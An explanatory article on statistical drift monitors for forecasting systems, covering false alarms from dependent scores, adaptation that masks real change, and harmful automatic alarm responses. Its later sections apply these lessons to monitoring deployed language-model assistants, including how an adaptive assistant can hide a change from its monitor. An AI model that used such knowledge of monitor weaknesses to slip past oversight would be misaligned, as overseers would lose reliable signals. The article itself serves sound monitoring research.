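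When everything else was kept the same, using overlapping labels instead of fresh ones raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59. With a filter that was still learning, the number rose from 1 or 2 to 54 or 55.

Thinning means keeping only some of the scores. If the monitor keeps every 96th score, those from the ideal scorer are independent and the 5% limit holds again. On the real streams, thinning cut the share of replays with an alarm from 63% to 3%, or from 67% to 4% when labels arrived late. The comparison used the same number of consecutive scores, so having fewer scores doesn't alone explain the reduction. But no theorem covers the real streams, and weather still produced alarms in 13% to 19% of the thinned replays.

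The forecasting models' errors were also dependent before filtering. When Han and colleagues kept only every 96th score from these raw errors, 26 of 45 clean runs still had an alarm. Spacing observations by the length of the overlap can't remove dependence that lasts longer than the overlap.

### Replacing the detector does not repair its input

Han and Qu fed the same p-values to Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM e-detectors. Both raised alarms in all 135 runs, at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, although the streams were at most about five times as long as the intended average run length. On independent synthetic p-values, the detectors behaved as intended.

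WATCH, the weighted conformal monitor, did no better. It raised an alarm in all 180 runs of the later study, in 141 of them before its reweighting had begun. Han and colleagues chose the input features and settings, so other configurations might perform differently. Still, although WATCH allows for a changing mix of inputs, these errors also depended on each other.

### Adaptation can hide the change

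The studies also found the opposite failure, in which a monitor misses a real change. Han and colleagues shifted all the labels by a fixed amount partway through each stream. The filter adapted to the shift within 96 steps, so its errors jumped and then fell back. The original forecasting model, which didn't adapt, had scores 14 to 17 times their normal level for at least 2,000 steps.

An e-detector with a threshold of 400 ran on every 96th score. Within 960 steps of the change, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when run on the original model's errors, and in none when run on the filter's errors. It raised no alarms over the same period in the unchanged streams. Over the much longer remainder of the streams, a live version detected the change in 43 of 45 runs but raised alarms in 8 of the 45 unchanged streams. Because the errors are dependent, the detector has no proven average run length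 here.

A monitor that tracks only an adaptive system's current errors can miss a change that the system is compensating for. Keeping a frozen copy of the system as a reference makes the change visible. It doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because successful adaptation is often what the team wants.

### When the alarm does the damage

In these systems, an alarm automatically made the filter treat its own estimates as less certain, so that it followed new data more closely. During a disturbance in the weather stream, the monitor raised an alarm every five to ten steps, which kept this response active. With one forecasting model, the squared error at the worst step reached about 115,500, compared with 9,800 for the same filter without a monitor. With the other two models, all six clean runs went so far wrong that the researchers' safety limit ended them.

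The main cause was one part of the response, a sudden increase in the filter's uncertainty about its estimates. Removing only that part cut the number of runs that hit the safety limit from 60 of 450 to 1 of 450. These runs gave the filter each full set of 96 labels immediately, which is impossible in real forecasting. When labels arrived with realistic delays, the full response caused only 2 runs to hit the limit, but on the clean weather stream the filter with this response still had higher errors than the unmonitored filter for all three models.

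Even a correct alarm doesn't determine the right response, because temporary label errors and lasting changes set off the same alarm. In another test with delayed labels, an alarm switched the system back to the original forecasting model for 480 steps. This cut the error by about 30% when the labels were temporarily wrong, but roughly doubled it when the change was real and lasting.

A fixed cutoff that limited or skipped extreme updates was the most useful protection against isolated bad labels. It has no false-alarm guarantee, and it intervened on about a third of clean steps, compared with a nominal rate of 0.1%. Han and Qu warn that a team that evaluates such a system only as a whole may credit the statistical guarantee with a benefit that comes from the cutoff.

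### What carries over to language models

All of this evidence comes from time-series forecasters, five fixed streams and mainly one kind of filter. The alarm rates aren't direct evidence about language models, and a team monitoring independent outputs wouldn't have 96-step overlaps or a Kalman filter to reset.

Some of the mechanisms have close counterparts in monitoring a deployed assistant. If a judge rereads the whole conversation after every turn, one early fault can lower all the later scores, just as one surprising value affected 96 forecasts. A daily monitor that uses the average of the past week has the same problem. A learned scoring rule or a normalization that is still adjusting can create a trend in the scores when the assistant hasn't changed. An assistant that updates its memory or retrieval system in response to feedback may hide a change from its own monitor.

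Automatic responses to alarms are the most worrying case. A false alarm could switch users to a weaker fallback model or start retraining on unrepresentative outputs. If the new outputs then trigger another alarm, the cycle can repeat. A reversible action with a limit on how often it runs seems much safer, especially while nobody has measured the monitor's false-alarm rate on the actual service.

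### Which remedies restore a theorem?

The best remedy depends on what the team can control.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent probes | Exact limit on false alarms | Fresh random prompts and no shared server state |
| Random routing between versions | Exact limit on false alarms | Assignment is random for each conversation |
| One bet per conversation | Exact limit on false alarms | Each conversation's average is fair given earlier ones |
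| Spaced observations | Exact only if dependence ends within the gap | The team knows how long dependence lasts |
| Null hypothesis about conditional means | Exact under any dependence | The hypothesis matches what the team wants to know |
| Trial runs on unchanged data | Reassurance only | The trials resemble the live service |

Probes make the data independent by design, but they show only how the assistant answers the probes. Routing live traffic at random gives some of the same protection. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) describes a test in which a gambler sees a patient's outcome and bets on which treatment the patient received. If treatment has no effect, the outcome doesn't help the gambler guess the treatment, so the bet is fair even if the patients change over time.

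A team that still runs the old version of its assistant can toss a coin to choose which version answers each conversation, then bet in the same way on which one answered. With one output per conversation, the best bet needs about 870 outputs to detect a rise from 2% to 5%, far more than 184, but daily cycles and an unknown healthy rate no longer cause false alarms. A change in the judge doesn't cause them either, because it affects both versions, as long as the judge can't tell which version it is scoring.

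A test that bets once per conversation can handle ordinary live traffic. Its guarantee is exact if the scores are bounded, the healthy mean is known, and the conversations are independent. Lindon's regression methods have an exact guarantee for normally distributed data, but for general clustered data the guarantee holds only as the number of clusters approaches infinity.

Spacing slows detection. If the monitor keeps every 96th output, a detection time of 184 scores becomes about 17,700 outputs. It is also hard to know whether a gap is long enough, since a fault or a popular topic can last for days.

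The other exact approach changes the null hypothesis. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) studies how often prediction intervals miss. If a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, the result at each step minus the probability of a miss given the past has an expected value of zero, whatever shifts occur. A confidence sequence can therefore bound the average of these probabilities since launch, even when the data are dependent.

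This theorem still doesn't solve the problem of shared flags. After the first flag in a faulty conversation, the next nine outputs are certain to be flagged, so the average flag probability over the ten outputs is about 90%. An alarm would correctly indicate a high fault rate in these outputs, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had become worse in general.

Fang also proves that without assumptions about the shifts, no useful method can guarantee a low miss rate at every step, because a sudden change can always make the next interval miss. A method can guarantee the average miss rate over recent steps, but this remains inefficient if the window has a fixed length.

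A live stream may violate the premise in unexpected ways, so Han and Qu recommend testing the complete system on unchanged data and reporting the number of alarms. A team could run two identical copies of its assistant, or replay a healthy period, and then shuffle the conversations and replay them. If the alarms disappear after shuffling, the original order contained dependence or real drift. When Han and colleagues shuffled the forecast errors over a whole stream, the number of runs with an alarm fell from 45 of 45 to between 5 and 8.

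Counting alarms is more informative here than testing for correlation. In one synthetic experiment, a standard test found correlated p-values in 58 of 60 runs, but only 2 runs had a false alarm.

Trials can reveal a badly broken monitor quickly, but showing that a monitor's error rate is small takes many runs. Confirming with 95% confidence that at most 5% of healthy runs have an alarm requires 59 independent runs without one, and the result applies only to runs of the length tested. For an e-detector with a threshold of 100,000, the team can use shorter trials of 10,000 outputs, since at most 10% of healthy runs should have an alarm in that time. The automatic response to alarms should be active in some of these trials, so the team can compare the service with and without it before an alarm affects real users.
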